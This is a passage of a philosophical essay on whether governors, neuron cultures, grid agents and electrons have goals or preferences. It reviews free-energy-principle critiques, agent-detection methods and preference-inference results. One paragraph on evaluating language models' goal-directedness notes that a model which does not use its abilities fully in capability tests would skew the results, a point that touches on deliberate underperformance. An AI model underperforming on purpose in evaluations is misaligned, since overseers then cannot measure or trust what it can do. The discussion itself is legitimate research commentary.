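Baltieri and colleagues attribute the model to an observer and do not conclude that governors make predictions. The terms z and w express the observer's uncertainty, and the large value of α is the observer's assumption. Looking for them inside the governor would be a category mistake. They compare this with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons. It would be odd to say that an electron calculates its distance from the other one and then applies the right force. They suggest that locating such a model inside the system may be an instance of Jaynes's mind-projection fallacy.

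The details of Baltieri and colleagues' model support their view. When the mill owner disconnects the looms, ψ₀, the governor's supposed preference, changes from 60 to 66 degrees, although nobody has touched the governor. Doubling the flywheel's weight halves π_z, the governor's supposed confidence in its observation of the arms, but the flywheel belongs to the engine, and the arms indicate their angle as accurately as before. Baltieri and colleagues also note that one could reverse the description and treat the engine as an agent that acts to control its observations of the governor.

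The governor's feedback is real, though. If the linkage to the valve breaks, the engine's speed no longer affects the steam supply, and a drop in load may make the engine race. A thermostat also works by feedback, but the governor has no separate dial setting that the speed is compared with. The free-energy description does not add such a part or explain why it is missing.

### What the objections target

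The philosopher Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, calls the general error reification, which means mistaking part of a model for part of the world. Andrews compares the free energy principle to a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka wrote in 1910 for reacting chemicals and Vito Volterra later used for predators and prey in the Adriatic. The shared equations do not imply that chemicals hunt each other. On this view, the principle is a mathematical structure with no empirical content until a scientist says what its symbols stand for. Andrews writes that a system "prefers" its usual states as a cat likes a laptop or a ball likes to roll downhill. The cat may really have a preference, but the mathematics does not distinguish it from the ball.

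Andrews also traces the principle back to Jaynes, who reinterpreted the mathematics of gases as a method of inference for physicists with limited information. In Jaynes's version, only the physicist makes inferences. In Friston's, the physicist also models the system, whether a gas, a cell or a brain, as making inferences, so the physicist can project their own inferences onto it in a way that Jaynes's version did not allow.

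Markov blankets raise a similar problem. They began as a tool for deciding which variables in a statistical model can safely be ignored. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) call these "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between things and their surroundings. They argue that the literature conflates the two. Pearl blankets are well established as a tool, but one can conclude little about minds from them, and could conclude more from Friston blankets only with strong further assumptions.

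*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) responds to critics who say that many systems seem to have several Markov blankets at once, and that flames and organisms fit the idea badly because matter passes through them. It attributes much of the difficulty to an earlier focus on fixed boundaries and proposes boundaries that can move. But better methods for finding a flame's edge would not show that the flame has beliefs. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), which studies chemical patterns that grow and divide, says that a blanket is necessary but not sufficient for reading a system as making inferences. There must also be a smooth relation between the expected states inside the system and those outside it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses Markov blankets in a theory of agency but denies that they make something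 an agent. It tries to explain agency by how a system organises, measures and controls itself.

Another objection is that the principle's supporters treat a truth about everything that persists as a theory of the brain. Daniel Williams, whose 2020 paper Andrews quotes, writes that the principle "does not advance a causal hypothesis" about how systems organise themselves. Some writers have credited it with predictions about anatomy, such as that the cortex has more connections running from higher areas to lower ones than from lower to higher. Andrews replies that these predictions come from particular models of the cortex. If anatomists found the opposite pattern, that would be evidence against those models, but the principle would still apply to the brain, as it would to a governor. By the same reasoning, finding the predicted pattern does not support the claim that governors have beliefs.

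Even a true description may be useless as an explanation. Suppose rust makes the governor's linkage stick until the arms have moved by three degrees. An engineer who thinks of the governor as a feedback device will expect the engine's speed to wander, because small errors go uncorrected. Someone who started from the governor's supposed beliefs would have to invent a belief with the same effect as the rust, then derive the same result. Steven Byrnes, among others, doubts that the principle is useful. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers him point by point and finds none of his arguments both valid and strong. It considers active inference doomed as a general theory of agency but still useful, as Newtonian mechanics is. Baltieri and colleagues also see a use for it, as a common language for control theory, neuroscience and statistics. But a description's usefulness to scientists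 is not evidence that the governor has preferences.

### A map of things that behave like maps

In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston argue that it is itself a fallacy to accuse the free energy principle of confusing map and territory. They distinguish the scientist's model of a whole system from the simpler model that the system's internal states seem to encode. The scientist's model is a map of a part of the world that behaves as if it were a map. Because the theory keeps the two models apart, they see no confusion.

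Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the principle gives the best possible model of a physical system, given what the modeller knows, because it is mathematically equivalent to Jaynes's method of maximum entropy. That method chooses the probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond the known facts. But a weather service that used it to produce the best possible forecast would not have shown that storms make forecasts. They also concede that the modeller must supply the right constraints, and that in any real case these largely determine the model.

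They hold that a boundary is symmetrical, so a thing's environment is also an agent that models the thing. This has the awkward consequence that the ocean would have beliefs about the submarine, and the engine about the governor. Friston and colleagues say instead that the environment will not show the same purposeful behaviour, because random fluctuations affect it more than they affect the thing inside. But that makes the difference only one of noise, so an environment with few enough fluctuations would also be an agent.

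The same three researchers, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, moved closer to their critics in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025). They describe inference by a physical object as a "useful explanatory fiction". They state that the generative model, which covers both the object and its surroundings, belongs to the scientist and is not encoded inside the object. They think it would arguably be a map-territory fallacy after all to say that the brain encodes this model.

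This concession matters more for preferences than for beliefs. Internal states can at least carry information about the outside, as the navigator's plot does, whether or not we call that a belief. But preferences enter the theory as the probabilities that the generative model assigns to sensory outcomes. If that model is the scientist's, the principle gives no reason to attribute the preferences to the thing. Unless someone finds a part of the thing that ranks outcomes, we can only describe it as if it had preferences.

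### What "as if" commits one to

Friston has long qualified his claims with phrases like "as if" and "appears to". In *The Physics of 'As If'*, written in response to a 2025 book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, he says that "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence, not a loose comparison. Astronomers can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating the Moon as a sphere, although anyone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that, at a suitable scale, inference is likewise an exact description of neural activity.

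Kirchhoff agrees about the mathematics. In *Response to Karl Friston*, he compares the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a hollow will rise to the same height on the other. The law is correct for a ball without friction or air resistance, and no real ball is like that. Kirchhoff thinks the free energy principle, like Galileo's respected law, holds only in an idealised model. A reader of the exchange objected that Galileo only left out friction and air resistance, whereas describing neurons as making inferences adds something, namely meaning.

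That objection is too strong if it rules out any physical account of inference, since people make inferences and their brains are physical. But a mathematical equivalence is no evidence that the governor makes inferences, just as it was no evidence that a planet tries to follow its orbit. An exact equivalence is no better evidence than an approximate one.

Friston and colleagues go further and say that nobody can find out whether a description in terms of inference fits a thing's internal workings, because internal states are by construction hidden behind the blanket. But a governor's linkage is in plain view, and neuroscientists record from living brains, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. Internal states are hidden from someone who observes only the boundary. An investigator can open a device to examine whether a stored ranking guides it, though that question may be hard to answer.

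### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between being a model and having one. The governor is a model of the engine because an observer can tell the engine's speed from the angle of the governor's arms, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. They think brains may well have models, which could help explain imagination and deliberate action. They see the difference as one of degree, and think a scientist may suppose that a system has a model if this leads to new testable predictions.

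Someone who knows her house can find the bathroom in the dark. If a builder moves the door while she is away and nobody tells her, she will walk into the new wall. We can predict that mistake only by assuming that she has a stored plan of the house, which is now out of date. If the builder tells her, she will take the new route at once, before she has ever walked it. Assuming that the governor has a similar stored plan doesn't let us predict anything that we couldn't predict from the shape of its linkage.

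Similarly, the governor's usual states fit a preference ranking, but no ranking inside the governor guides what it does.

Friston and colleagues also recognise differences between systems. They exclude things without active states from any claim about sentience, and they allow that a thermostat shows only a weak, even trivial, kind of sentient behaviour. They contrast models that cover brief periods, which produce reflex-like responses such as a bacterium's swimming, with models that extend far into the future, which produce curiosity. In their most agent-like systems, actions affect internal states only through the senses, so the system has to infer what it is doing. They say that a fish of this kind would believe it was being carried through the water and that, luckily, this kept bringing food to its mouth.

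In one of their simulations, a program plans far enough ahead to choose what information to gather. It views a picture through a small moving window and compares three hypotheses: the picture shows a face upright, upside down or rotated. Before each of eight eye movements, it estimates how much information it would gain from each location, then moves the window to the one with the highest estimate. The programmers had switched off any preference among outcomes, but they could have entered one, and the program would then have moved the window elsewhere. A ranking does guide behaviour here, because the program calculates expected free energy for several options and acts on the result. The governor satisfies the same principle without calculating anything, so the program's ranking comes from its code rather than from the principle.

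### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, together with Friston and other academics, applied the free energy principle to living cells. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the firing of neurons in certain regions moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation if the paddle hit the ball, and about four seconds of irregular stimulation if it missed. The researchers reasoned from the principle that the cells should come to act in ways that made their input more predictable.

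After the first five minutes, the cultures kept the ball in play for longer than they had at the start, though they still played poorly. In one control condition, silence replaced both kinds of feedback. In another, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Cultures in these conditions did not show the same improvement, which suggests that the contrast between regular and irregular stimulation mattered.

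The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In the paper, "sentient" meant responsive to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, a definition that does not mention feeling. In 2023, neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense and that the results did not justify it. In the same year, Forough Habibollahi and colleagues reported that the cultures' activity during play moved closer to a critical state, between dying out and spreading everywhere. They found that this state was not enough for learning without feedback on the cells' actions.

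The improvement supports the hypothesis that irregular stimulation changes neurons' later activity in a way that makes such stimulation rarer. It does not confirm the broader free energy principle, which applies equally to the cultures that failed to improve. The consequences of the cells' past activity changed how they responded to the same ball, which goes beyond anything the governor does.

The result is still weak evidence of a preference for predictable input. Irregular stimulation might break up the pattern of firing that came before it, while regular stimulation leaves the pattern intact. Patterns that led to hits would then last longer than patterns that led to misses. Similarly, sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate is still, because it is thrown off everywhere else. To show that a preference guides the paddle, experimenters would have to find activity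 in the network that distinguishes the two kinds of stimulation before either arrives, and then redirect the paddle by altering that activity alone.

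## Whether behaviour alone can show that a moving object has a goal

Sometimes an observer can see how an object moves but not how it works, as when a birdwatcher follows a distant speck. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate, from movements alone, the probability that an object is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which only reacts to what it encounters. They tested it on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right across a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta).

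### Scoring a triangle

Devices in this experiment respond only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 situations, and a device has a habit for each. The scoring program averages over all possible habits, which is equivalent to learning them as it goes. When the triangle first faces a wall after moving up, the program gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle moves left, the program gives left a probability of 2/5 the next time this situation occurs, and 3/6 the time after that if the triangle moves left again.

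An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and knows the way to it. At each step, it makes the best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. The program averages over the four balloons and over every value of ε from 0 to 1, so it allows for poor navigators. Suppose each step has only one best move, and the triangle makes it 20 times in a row. Averaging (1 − ε)²⁰ over ε gives 1/21, and the balloon the triangle is heading for has a weight of 1/4, so the path has a probability of about 1/84 under the agent hypothesis. If every move were chosen at random, the probability would be about one in a trillion.

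The two hypotheses start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of the path's probability under each hypothesis, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
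| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.85 puts the odds that the triangle heading straight for the magenta balloon is an agent at about 940 to 1. The odds for the triangle that wandered to the blue balloon are higher, at about 98,000 to 1, because a long journey gives more evidence than a short one, even if the traveller makes mistakes. For the wall-follower, the scores favour a device by more than 100 billion to one. (The paper prints a final probability that corresponds to only 30 million to one, apparently by mistake.)

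The triangle that changed course looks like an agent only if the program allows agents to change goals. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1, which is worse than the device hypothesis. The program makes changes of goal improbable because, if they carried no penalty, any path could count as the pursuit of a series of goals.

Random motion gives the least informative result. Neither hypothesis predicts the path better than blind guessing, which would score 138.6. The program still reports a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only two hypotheses and both fit badly.

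Orseau and colleagues also discuss three examples informally. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that particular path, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo can play Go well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

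They say that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. The list of goals alone makes a large difference. It contains only four balloons, so the wall-follower could not have scored well as an agent. If an observer added "stay beside a wall" to the list, the same path might count as skilled pursuit of that goal. The list of devices matters just as much. The droplet that finds the shortest way through a maze to acid would probably be classified as an agent here, because no device on the list can follow a chemical gradient.

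The experimenters also chose the triangle's moves, so when it headed for the magenta balloon, the goal behind the movement was theirs. The program could detect that something was steering the triangle towards the balloon, but not whether the triangle was steering itself.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor and colleagues consider an observer who may attribute to a system any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings. They represent the goal and beliefs by an imaginary environment, which sends the system signals and at each step may register a success that the system cannot observe. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance than the system's own of at least one success in that environment. Every system has some permissible attribution, because all policies do equally well in an environment where success never comes.

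Attributing a goal and beliefs to a system is useless if the same attribution would fit any other behaviour too. A better attribution fits only the system's actual policy, so that someone who knew only the goal and beliefs could work out what the system will do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that such an attribution exists for every deterministic policy and for no others.

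Their proof assigns to the system the goal of doing exactly what it does. As long as the system keeps to its policy, it has a 3/4 chance of success at each step in an imaginary environment. After it first departs from the policy, success is impossible. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero. Suppose the policy is always to go left, and a rival goes right at the third step. The rival has had three chances to succeed by then, and the probability that it misses all of them is 1/64. Any rival that might depart has some chance of never succeeding, so the policy is the only one certain to succeed. By the same reasoning, a rock on a hillside has the goal of staying where it is, like Dennett's lectern.

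A policy that tosses a coin to decide what to do can't be uniquely best. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for two other policies, one that always does what this one does on heads and one that always does what it does on tails, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and name the agent-or-device test as an approach that would have to overcome it. The theorem leaves determinism as the only feature of behaviour that an observer could look for in goal-seekers. Determinism is not a reliable sign of a goal, since a rock behaves deterministically and a hesitant person may not. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem only by restricting the goals in advance.

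Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't help. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always attribute beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that the system has not succeeded yet. This assumption can make sense in planning. For example, someone who has posted an urgent letter and can't find out whether it arrived should plan for the case in which it got lost, because if it arrived there is nothing left to do.

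### Wanting to win and playing well

The theorem assumes that the system pursues its goal as well as possible. Real people make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes makes it even harder for an observer to infer the goal from behaviour. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and doing it very well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π. Even an observer who knows the policy completely cannot tell which R and p are hers, because far too many pairs satisfy p(R) = π.

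Suppose a triangle stands between a red balloon on its left and a blue one on its right, and always goes left. On a rational reading, left is worth 1 to it and right is worth 0, and it picks whichever is worth more. On an anti-rational reading, left is worth −1 and right is worth 0, and it picks whichever is worth less. On an indifferent reading, both are worth 0, and it goes left whatever they are worth. Each reading predicts the same move every time, so watching for longer can't show which is correct. Swapping the balloons doesn't settle it either, because if the triangle then goes right, the observer can attach the values to the colours instead of the directions, and all three readings fit again.

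Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, consisting of a planner and a set of values, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn a pair into its opposite just by reversing the signs of the values and making the planner reverse them back. So if a sensible account of someone's wishes is reasonably short, the account on which they want the exact opposite is about as short.

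The sensible account of a person's behaviour is probably not among the shortest, because it has to specify the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats her as indifferent to every outcome needs only her policy and a reward of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is not among the shortest, but they do not prove it. Their results also hold only for reasonable programming languages, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

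They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply these. People often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions. There may still be a fact about what the chess player wants. To conclude from the record of her games that there is none would be the negative form of Jaynes's error, because it treats a limit of one kind of evidence as a fact about her.

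However, if the triangle has no part that registers disappointment, corrects mistakes or does anything except move left, the rational and anti-rational readings may describe the same arrangement.

### Shorter descriptions

We can't use simplicity to distinguish a wish from its opposite, but it may still help us decide whether to speak of wishes at all. Dividing each of Orseau and colleagues' scores by ln 2 gives the number of bits an efficient code would need to record the path. The straight run to the magenta balloon takes about 26 bits if we treat the triangle as a device and 16 if we treat it as an agent.

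Suppose a triangle on a grid of 100 cells always moves towards a flag. At two bits per move, a table listing its move in each cell takes 200 bits. A description by goal needs a route-finding program, say 500 bits long, and seven bits to name the flag's cell. For a single flag position, the table is shorter. But if the observer sees the triangle reach the flag in ten different places, ten tables take 2,000 bits, while the program and ten cell names take 570. This is a numerical example of Bennett's idea that an explanation by goals has to unite cases that no one mechanism covers.

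The criterion also rules out the rock's supposed goal in McGregor and colleagues' proof, which is to do exactly what the rock does. Stating that goal requires describing what the rock does, so the statement can never be shorter than the mechanical description, and the goal explains nothing.

There are still two problems. The first is that the length of a description depends on the language and on what the observer counts. If she counts only the length of a program, she can describe any agent as a device by including a route-finder in it, which adds a fixed length. If she also counts running time, the totals for devices can become so large that everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the length counted for a goal, which is reasonable, but no observation requires it. The second problem is that a description may be short because it leaves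 things out. "It wants to win at Go" predicts that AlphaGo's network will play a strong move, but there are often several, and only the long list of numbers determines which one it plays.

The other problem is that brevity doesn't establish guidance, since "light takes the quickest path" is a very short description too.

### What a limited system could be trying to do

McGregor and colleagues suspect that we can tell better attributions from worse ones by considering the limits on what a system can remember and work out. They adapt an old puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endlessly many identical exits, and the driver wants the second, but he has no memory, so he never knows whether he has already passed one. If he always drives on, he never leaves the motorway, and if he always turns off, he takes the first exit. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he takes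 the second with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at one quarter when p = ½.

Among drivers without memory, only one who in effect tosses a fair coin at every exit does best. If the drivers had unlimited memory, no random policy could be uniquely best. Behaviour that looks like noise may therefore turn out to fit a definite goal once the observer knows what the system cannot do.

A player's limits can also rule out some readings of her behaviour. Suppose the losing chess player can look only two moves ahead. She avoids every trap two moves deep but falls into traps three moves deep. She isn't a brilliant player trying to lose, because she would have to see the deeper traps to fall into them on purpose. Her limits don't rule out the perverse reading, on which she wants to lose but always picks the move that seems to her least likely to make her lose. This reading requires no more foresight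 than the ordinary one.

### Whether a rock computes

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a simple kind that takes no input. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so we can label its successive states however we like. For example, a program might make a traffic light go from red to green to amber and back to red. If a rock passes through states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ in turn, we can let r₁ and r₄ stand for red, r₂ for green and r₃ for amber, and by Putnam's argument the rock has run the program.

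David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object runs a program only if it would also have followed the program from other starting states. If someone had started the traffic light at amber, it would have gone to red next. Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock did pass through. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet this requirement, so he also required the separate parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. A computer that adds two numbers has one set of components for the first number and another for the second, and changing the state of either set changes the sum.

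The theorem on goals supports the same conclusion. A policy specifies how a system would respond to every possible input, and the trivial goal still fits it. So an observer who can send the system any signal, but can't look inside it, can't rule out that goal.

### Beliefs assigned to inner states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test for an observer who can see a machine's internal states. POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are problems in which someone has to act well without seeing everything that matters. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for that input. The machine's output must also be the best action, given the belief and whatever goal the observer has named.

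In their example, the machine's whole internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The observer reads it as the probability that some hidden condition is A and not B, so 0 means certainty that it is B. The observer assumes that B then changes to A half the time, which makes A and B equally likely before the next signal arrives. That signal has a probability of 4/5 under A and 2/5 under B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should become 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, and the machine's rule does change the number from 0 to 0.67. For the other signal, Bayes' rule and the machine's rule both give 0.25. An observer who labelled the states at random, as Putnam labelled the rock's, would almost certainly fail this check.

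The goal in the example is less certain. Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, but when the machine's number is 1, it chooses an action worth 0 over one worth 4, and the later consequences don't make up the difference. Its choices make sense if the payoffs are costs. The problem comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik, which is about costs. The mistake is easy to correct, but it illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the test determines whether the payoffs are rewards or costs only by assuming that the machine chooses well.

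Some interpretations also pass too easily. If there is only one possible hidden condition and every action has the same payoff, the belief never has to change and no action is a mistake, so every machine passes. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, so whether something counts as an agent still depends partly on the observer. They also require the machine to apply Bayes' rule exactly, which few animals could do. But the test does make it possible for a detailed interpretation to be wrong, because the more an observer claims a machine believes, the more its internal changes have to match those claims.

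### Experiments on goals

Watching an object also tells us less about whether it has a goal than changing its surroundings does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that we can credit a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees with the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The paper concludes that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame, which settles where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. It considers these choices arbitrary.

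The choices may be less arbitrary than that. If someone turns the dial to 17, a working thermostat will adjust to the new setting and the broken one will not. An observer has to decide that this difference matters, but the result of the test doesn't depend on her.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal, specified separately from the movement, predicts that movement. A mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs towards it 80% of the time. They predict its moves from the hypothesis that it wants cheese, using the noisy chooser's formula with the best-fitting β. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The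 score is also 0.69 if the mouse always runs away, unless the observer chooses to give avoidance a negative sign.

The measure sensibly gives zero for any goal that the system can't affect, but it scores goals that depend only on what the system does much too highly. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the supposed goal concerns the system's own actions, which is the trivial goal again. The molecule that is relaxed 88% of the time is a similar case. If one treats its shape as a decision and low energy as the goal, it scores 0.33, well above the mouse. Its energy depends entirely on its shape, so the score shows only that it is in one shape more often than the other.

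In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a policy moved through a grid by the best route to a target area. As the researchers enlarged the area, the policy's score for having it as a goal fell, since almost any route would have reached it. But when they let the program search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest squares of the target, so those squares seemed to be its goal. The researchers suggest that changing the conditions could separate true goals from accidental ones. If someone blocked the nearest squares, a policy whose goal was the whole area would go to another part of it.

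In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard take this difficulty much further. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would accept cream cheese, and whether it wants the cheese or only an end to its hunger. An experimenter can answer any one of these questions by offering the mouse a choice, but there is always another question. This is a good reason to doubt that observers can ever state a goal completely, but a weaker reason to doubt that the mouse has one, since a hungry person has a goal even though she can't say exactly which foods she would accept.

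Newer measures, developed for AI language models, are meant to separate wanting from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tower from blocks, and random choices give 10 centimetres on average. A model that measures blocks badly could reach 30 by using its abilities fully, but it reaches 25. It scores (25 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.75, even if a model that measured better could have reached 50. This score would distinguish a model that lacks ability from one that doesn't use the ability it has, but someone has to measure the abilities first. If a model doesn't use them fully in those tests, they will be underestimated and its score will be too high.

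*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates agents in a grid by how often they reach the goal and by what share of their moves are the best available. An agent that makes nine perfect moves out of ten but stops one square short scores 90% on the second measure and zero on the first. Both measures assume a goal that the researchers chose, so they show how well the agent pursues that goal but can't reveal a different one.

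### Looking for goals inside

MacDermott and colleagues expect that reading the algorithm inside a system would be more reliable than watching its behaviour, but harder. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a crude version of this idea. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights (its internal numbers) which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They argue that goals are not directly encoded in weights, because networks can do the same task in many ways.

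The result may instead reflect the weakness of the program, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. Giving a network examples from both tasks and checking its answers would show which one it had learned, so the information was in the weights, but not in a form that this program could read. Their better evidence comes from recordings of mouse brains, in which neurons track how far the animal has got in a task. A mouse may be guided by a record of its progress without having a separate picture of the destination, and an investigator who looked only for the picture would miss what guides it.

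Brett Kagan, who led the experiment with neurons and Pong, has also turned from behaviour to internal processes, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues observe that behaviour can mislead in both directions. The best player at a poker table may lose because of her cards, and a system that imitates an agent may have none of an agent's inner workings. They sort systems into three classes by how the systems process information. Class I systems respond to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems combine present and past inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of the system's own activity. Kagan and his colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents.

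The classes are hard to apply even to a familiar case, because Kagan and colleagues list simple on/off thermostats under both Class I and Class II. The classes may also be too strict, at least as a test for preference. A route planner that never learns applies the same rule to its stored travel times every day, so it does not qualify for Class III, but those times still guide its choice of road.

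## Whether the preferences of electrons would matter morally

Kagan and his colleagues would deny that even a route planner has preferences. At the other extreme, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks that electrons may have very faint preferences and that frustrating those preferences could matter morally. He argues this in *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He admits that the idea is speculative and may look like a parody, but he is sincere.

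### From a metal ball to 10⁸⁰ atoms

Tomasik first compares a metal ball to an animal. The forces on the ball combine into a net force that moves it, much as an animal takes in information, combines it and acts. An electron often "chooses" the path of least resistance. Two protons that repel each other resemble a hand jerking back from a hot stove, because in both cases a certain condition triggers a withdrawal. The hand is vastly more complicated, but Tomasik sees no point between protons and people at which a process becomes too simple to matter morally. He thinks consciousness, suffering and frustrated preference all come in degrees, and that basic physics has a tiny degree of each.

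The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, while Earth has about 10¹⁹ insects and 10¹⁰ people. If each atom has 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's moral weight, the atoms together matter as much as humanity. Even if each atom has far less weight than that, physical processes may still have more total moral weight than intelligent life over the long run. Tomasik generously allows intelligent life 10²⁰⁰ years, but empty space may go on fluctuating for something like 10^(10^(10^56)) years. He acknowledges a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that space in its final, quiet state doesn't fluctuate at all, which would weaken this part of the argument.

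The comparison with the ball assumes that a very abstract description of an animal's response still captures whatever matters about it. Forces of 3 newtons east and 4 newtons north move a ball as a single force of 5 newtons would, but no part of the ball calculates the combined force. Tomasik expects some readers to say that they don't care about unconscious reflexes either. He answers that a burn matters more when its effects spread through the brain, and that the repulsion of two protons could also leave traces in many neighbouring systems. But this assumes that a burn hurts because its effects spread, rather than because of what the brain does with them. An electron may also have no preferences at all, just as a pebble has no wealth, so the lack of a sharp line doesn't settle the matter.

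Finally, the arithmetic assumes that moral weights add up and that an atom's weight isn't far below 10⁻⁷⁰. All the atoms in the observable universe would together count for as much as 100,000 people if each had a weight of 10⁻⁷⁵, but for 100,000 times as much as humanity if each had a weight of 10⁻⁶⁵. We know of no way to measure which figure is closer to the truth.

Tomasik has doubts of his own. Particles may be ripples in fields that fill all of space, which would make it unclear what to count. He also distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake, because such arguments can be made for many strange causes. He regards panpsychism, the view that everything, or at least every basic thing, has some form of consciousness, as a moral attitude towards physical processes rather than a hypothesis that could be true or false.

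If it is an attitude, averaging over one's uncertainty can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is evenly divided between the view that a person matters as much as 10⁶⁰ atoms and the view that a person matters as much as 10⁸⁰. If she measures everything in persons, an atom's average weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the atoms outweigh humanity five billion times. If she holds the same opinions but measures everything in atoms, a person's average weight is about 5 × 10⁷⁹, and humanity outweighs the atoms five billion times. This is a version of what Tomasik calls the two-envelopes problem, and he knows of no objective exchange rate that would settle it. In practice he would put about a quarter of his efforts into the most speculative possibilities, such as suffering in physics, and the rest into animals, insects and the digital minds of the far future.

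### Utility functions for pieces of physics

Anyone who wanted to take electrons' preferences into account would first have to find out what they are. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposes a general method. Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's. Oesterheld wanted to state this view for a world that consists only of physics, where nothing comes labelled as an agent. The model world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Any finite pattern of cells counts as a structure. For a structure s and a utility function u, Bayes' rule gives

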